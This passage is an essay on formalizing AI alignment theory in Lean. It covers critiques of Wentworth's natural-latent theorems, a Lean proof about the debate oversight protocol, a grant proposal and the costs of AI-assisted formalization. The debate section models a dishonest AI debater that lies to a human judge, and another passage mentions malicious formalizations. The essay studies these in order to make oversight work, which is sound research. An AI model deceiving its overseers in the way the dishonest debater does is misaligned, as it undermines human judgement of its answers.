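Some readers of Wentworth's earlier work struggled to find out what his theorems assumed. In *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research*, Nate Soares (2023) describes questioning him throughout a trip that airline delays stretched to about 36 hours, and then at length online. One of the theorems involved a process that repeatedly picks a random variable from a large set and redraws its value given all the others. According to the theorem, once everything that this process leaves unchanged about the variables is known, variables far along any sequence carry almost no further information about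 any fixed quantity of finite entropy.

Soares built a counterexample that repeated the same variable. Wentworth replied that the variables had to be distinct, which meant the theorem needed infinitely many of them. Soares objected that the world has only finitely many windows, his example of an everyday concept that the theory should explain.

For example, if we toss a coin of unknown bias infinitely many times, redrawing the tosses one at a time never changes the long-run frequency of heads, so F contains the bias. With only a million tosses, redrawing can eventually turn any sequence into any other. F is then a constant, so the theorem gives no useful result.

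A Lean statement would have listed the infinite set among its hypotheses, so Soares could have found it within a minute. Wentworth conceded in the comments on the review that he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend his results to finite approximations. The 2025 paper answers this objection, since its theorems apply to as few as two observables and bound every error in bits.

### A checked theorem about debate

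Google DeepMind has formalized a result from a different part of alignment theory. In AI safety via debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge picks the winner. In theory, this lets a judge with limited time get correct answers to very hard problems. But the 2018 analysis assumed the debaters had unlimited computing power and covered only deterministic arguments. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) presents protocols in which an honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest one that uses exponentially many.

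The debate is about the result of a long computation that repeatedly consults an oracle, such as a person whose answers vary at random. In the Lean version, Alice states the probability that the next answer is "yes", and Bob accepts or rejects it. If he accepts, the protocol draws the answer at random with that probability and continues to the next step. If he rejects, the judge checks that probability, and the verdict ends the debate. The judge therefore checks at most one step, however long the computation is.

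The main assumption is that the computation is K-Lipschitz, meaning that if every answer's probability shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final result shifts by at most Kδ. When K is small, Alice gains little from small lies, and the judge can catch large ones by sampling the oracle. The number of samples the judge needs grows with K². For example, telling a probability of 0.5 from 0.6 takes about 100 samples, while telling 0.50 from 0.51 takes about 10,000. If a conclusion depends on 1,000 nearly certain steps all being right, K is about 1,000. Anyone relying on the theorem has to argue that K is small for the questions they care about.

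Reservoir's *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* lists the differences between the Lean theorem and the published one. The Lean version leaves out memory use and counts only oracle queries as time. Its sensitivity condition compares one fixed oracle with others close to it, whereas the paper's condition covers all pairs of nearby oracles, so the Lean theorem applies to slightly more computations. The honest side wins with probability at least 3/5. Irving explained that any probability above one half would do. Holding 101 debates and taking the majority verdict would raise 3/5 to about 98%.

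In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) called the theorem fairly simple and the paper "just a baby step", but pointed out that the basic definitions were now available for follow-up results. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) then proposed a new protocol. The 2023 theorem is still true, but its formal proof doesn't carry over to the new protocol.

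The theorem also assumes that the question comes with a fixed computation. *lunatic at large's Shortform* points out that many questions don't. Suppose we want to know whether a submarine will be watertight one kilometre down. We trust a physics simulation at nanometre resolution, but it would take ten thousand years to run. The post suggests asking each debater to name a resolution below which every simulation will support their answer. If one says a centimetre and the other a millimetre, we run the simulation at a millimetre. This extension is sensible, but the checked theorem doesn't include it.

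### Conjectures for stronger provers

Once someone has written a conjecture in Lean, anyone with computing power can try to prove it, and Lean checks each attempt automatically. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) collects 2,615 mathematical problems in Lean, 1,029 of them open research conjectures, and has already led to new discoveries.

Alignment theory gives a prover much less to work with. In a post, lunatic at large issued a "last call" for formalizing its questions and complained that Mathlib had almost no game theory. If a model with perfect reasoning appeared tomorrow, there would be no framework for checking its proofs about the questions lunatic at large works on.

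The Manifund proposal is meant to fill this gap. The applicant, a mathematician with some experience of Lean, wants to formalize definitions, theorems and conjectures from the work of Wentworth, Vanessa Kosoy, LawZero and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Conjectures that AI systems can't yet prove would be ready for later attempts with more computing power. The applicant expects AI systems to become far more reliable at proving statements than at writing faithful ones, and therefore thinks people should practise writing the statements themselves. If there is time, the applicant would also test how well people can spot a malicious formalization, and set up bounties that pay out when comparator accepts a proof.

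The project asked for between $7,000 for two months and $30,000 for six. As of 28 July 2026, nobody had bid on it.

The proposal acknowledges its main weakness, which is that alignment research needs good definitions and conjectures more than it needs proofs, and has no good mathematical definition of a "safe" AI system. A commenter on another proposal, to expand Mathlib for the sake of AI safety, raised the same objection by asking which mathematical problems we would want a machine to solve.

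Machine-checked theorems can answer some questions about natural latents, such as the exact value of C, or whether one constant works for every weighting of the errors. Writing test lemmas can also expose a bad definition, such as the 2025 error measure that made every latent perfectly redundant. But a reader noticed that problem without Lean, and Lean could not have provided a better measure.

### Was it too early to formalize?

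Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a longer critique in 2023, which Soares thought was better than his own. They wrote out the first full proofs of two of Wentworth's theorems, about a year and a half after he sketched them. Wentworth's claims about redundant information still had only rough proof sketches, and they wanted more precise statements throughout.

Wentworth replied that he adds formality only when he thinks it is the right formality. He thinks academic incentives push people to put making their work defensible ahead of finding out what is true. One critic answered that more precision would get Wentworth to true and useful results faster.

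Later events support both sides. A Lean library written in 2023 would have been full of theorems about infinite sets of variables, which the current theory doesn't need. But the definitions in the 2025 proof were already precise, and an early attempt to formalize it could have exposed a false result before it was announced.

Soares also raised an objection that more rigour would not have answered, about a generalization of the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem from statistics. The theorem assumes that observations are independent given some parameters, and that a small summary of the observations captures everything they reveal about those parameters. It concludes that the distribution has a simple mathematical form. Soares wanted to know why such summaries exist so often, which the theorem doesn't explain because it assumes they exist. Wentworth agreed that this was a big gap.

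The 2025 paper has the same gap. A redund is such a summary, and Theorems 1 and 2 only describe what follows if a good one exists. The 2026 theorem likewise assumes that a good noisy latent exists.

Soares also complained that Wentworth had oversold his results. A reader of the review disagreed, because Wentworth had always told him that the mathematics was at an early stage. Soares had heard the same caveats but stood by his complaint. He still liked Wentworth's intuitions and was on balance enthusiastic about the direction of the research.

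### What a proof cannot supply

Chan, Lang and Jenner pointed out that information theory ignores how hard it is to extract information. Suppose Bob's latent is Alice's passed through a one-way permutation, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to undo. Bob's latent then determines Alice's exactly, so H(ΛA|ΛB) is zero and the guarantee in Theorem 2 holds perfectly, but Alice could not feasibly compute her latent from Bob's. Wentworth agreed with this criticism and made it his main research topic at the time. The 2025 paper still measures translation by entropy, and Wentworth and Lorell promise translatability only "in principle".

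The critics also objected that natural latents depend on how we divide the world into variables. Take two particles that are either both near +1 or both near −1, with equal probability, and give each position a small independent Gaussian error of the same size. If the observables are the two positions, the shared sign is a good natural latent containing one bit of information. If the observables are instead the particles' midpoint and the distance between them, they are independent, so the natural latent is a constant.

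Wentworth replied that physics is local and so strongly favours dividing the world by place. One critic was not convinced, because physicists often describe particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it. The 2025 paper leaves the dispute open and assumes that the agents agree on a division. It also assumes that they make identical predictions, which two separately trained systems never quite do.

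Whether real minds use natural latents is an empirical question. Wentworth and Lorell cite encouraging evidence that different minds share concepts. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, neural networks contain structure that people can interpret, and engineers can merge parts of different networks. None of this measures a mediation or redundancy error, so it supports the claim that minds converge on similar concepts but doesn't show that those concepts are natural latents.

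The 2023 critique objected that there had been no major experiments, although the theory was meant to make them possible. Wentworth mentioned some simple checks on networks that recognize handwritten digits. Kirchner's 2026 test of condensation on small language models was more direct, but its results were mixed. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work full-time in this area, which may partly explain why there have been so few experiments.

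Human values are the hardest case. If they were natural latents, an AI system might already represent them in a form that people could find, and alignment would be much easier. Soares doubts this. He expects any definition loose enough to include windows to admit a huge number of natural abstractions, and he expects a mind's architecture, training and goals to determine which ones it uses. The theorems don't contradict him, because they require Bob's latent to explain the dependence between the same two observables as Alice's, and a system with no reason to model those observables may have no such latent. To apply Theorem 2 to human values, someone would have to name two observables that share them and show that the errors are small.

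### A proof that nobody can explain

When Lorell announced his proof, he refused to write it out in prose because it was "not suitable for even impolite human company". A reader asked whether the problem had been so hard because some intermediate theory that would make the proof short was missing, or because the conjecture itself was unnatural. The first answer would suggest new concepts to look for, and the second a better conjecture. Lorell had no idea, and called not having to study the proof closely "both a cost and selling point" of using Lean.

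The wrong proof of 2025 was easier to learn from. Wentworth and Lorell could explain every step and believed it had given them new insights into natural latents, and other people could follow the argument well enough to find the mistake. Reservoir's *Tau Ceti* describes a Lean library openly designed for scale and reuse at the expense of this kind of understanding, which is left to human-written libraries such as Mathlib.

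The situation has improved since August. Contributors had hoped that a tighter constant would come with a more informative proof, and one reader promised to spend as long as it took to understand a proof with a small constant. The proof of C < 7 comes with a blueprint, and the proof of a factor of 2 for binary observables has a version on paper. People will need to read them to find out whether either explains why the theorem is true.

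Even a clear proof might not matter much. One contributor who had spent a great many tokens on the problem worked on it mainly as a challenge and didn't think it was particularly important to the wider research programme. This is one person's opinion, but it fits the critiques above, whose main open questions don't include whether noise can be removed from a latent.

### What it costs now

Models have made writing Lean cheap. Garg needs a little less than a week's quota on a $200-a-month subscription, or about $45, to formalize one paper. UW PLSE's *Autoformalizing Double Rounding* (2026) is by a student with little experience of proof assistants beyond one class, who turned to Claude Opus 4.7 to formalize a paper. The student used so many tokens that the work would have been impossible without a sponsored subscription. One reader of Lorell's announcement had been running models on the same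 theorem just to use up his weekly quota before it reset.

People's time now costs more than AI. In the smaller version of the Manifund budget, $3,000 of the monthly $3,500 is salary and $200 is for AI. Garg calls checking the translation from paper to Lean the key bottleneck. His system collects each paper's definitions and theorem statements in one short file, has a model translate them back into ordinary mathematics, and has another model compare the result with the original. The models may share the same mistakes, so someone who can read Lean still has to check the translation. Three further papers in the library are only partly formalized because they depend on background results that the library doesn't yet contain.

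The field is so small that Lorell's month of work was between 1% and 8% of a year's research on natural abstractions, by Shallow Review's estimate. Spending more money on Lean won't necessarily help. *July-October 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* warns that venture capital invested in formal methods does not improve AI security by default, because someone has to apply the tools to the right problems.

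I think this theorem was worth the month of work. Several people had failed to prove it by hand, its statement is short enough to check by eye, and Wentworth and Lorell had already relied on it to change their definitions. The case is much weaker for Theorem 1, which anyone can verify on paper in a few minutes, and weaker still for definitions that may change next year.
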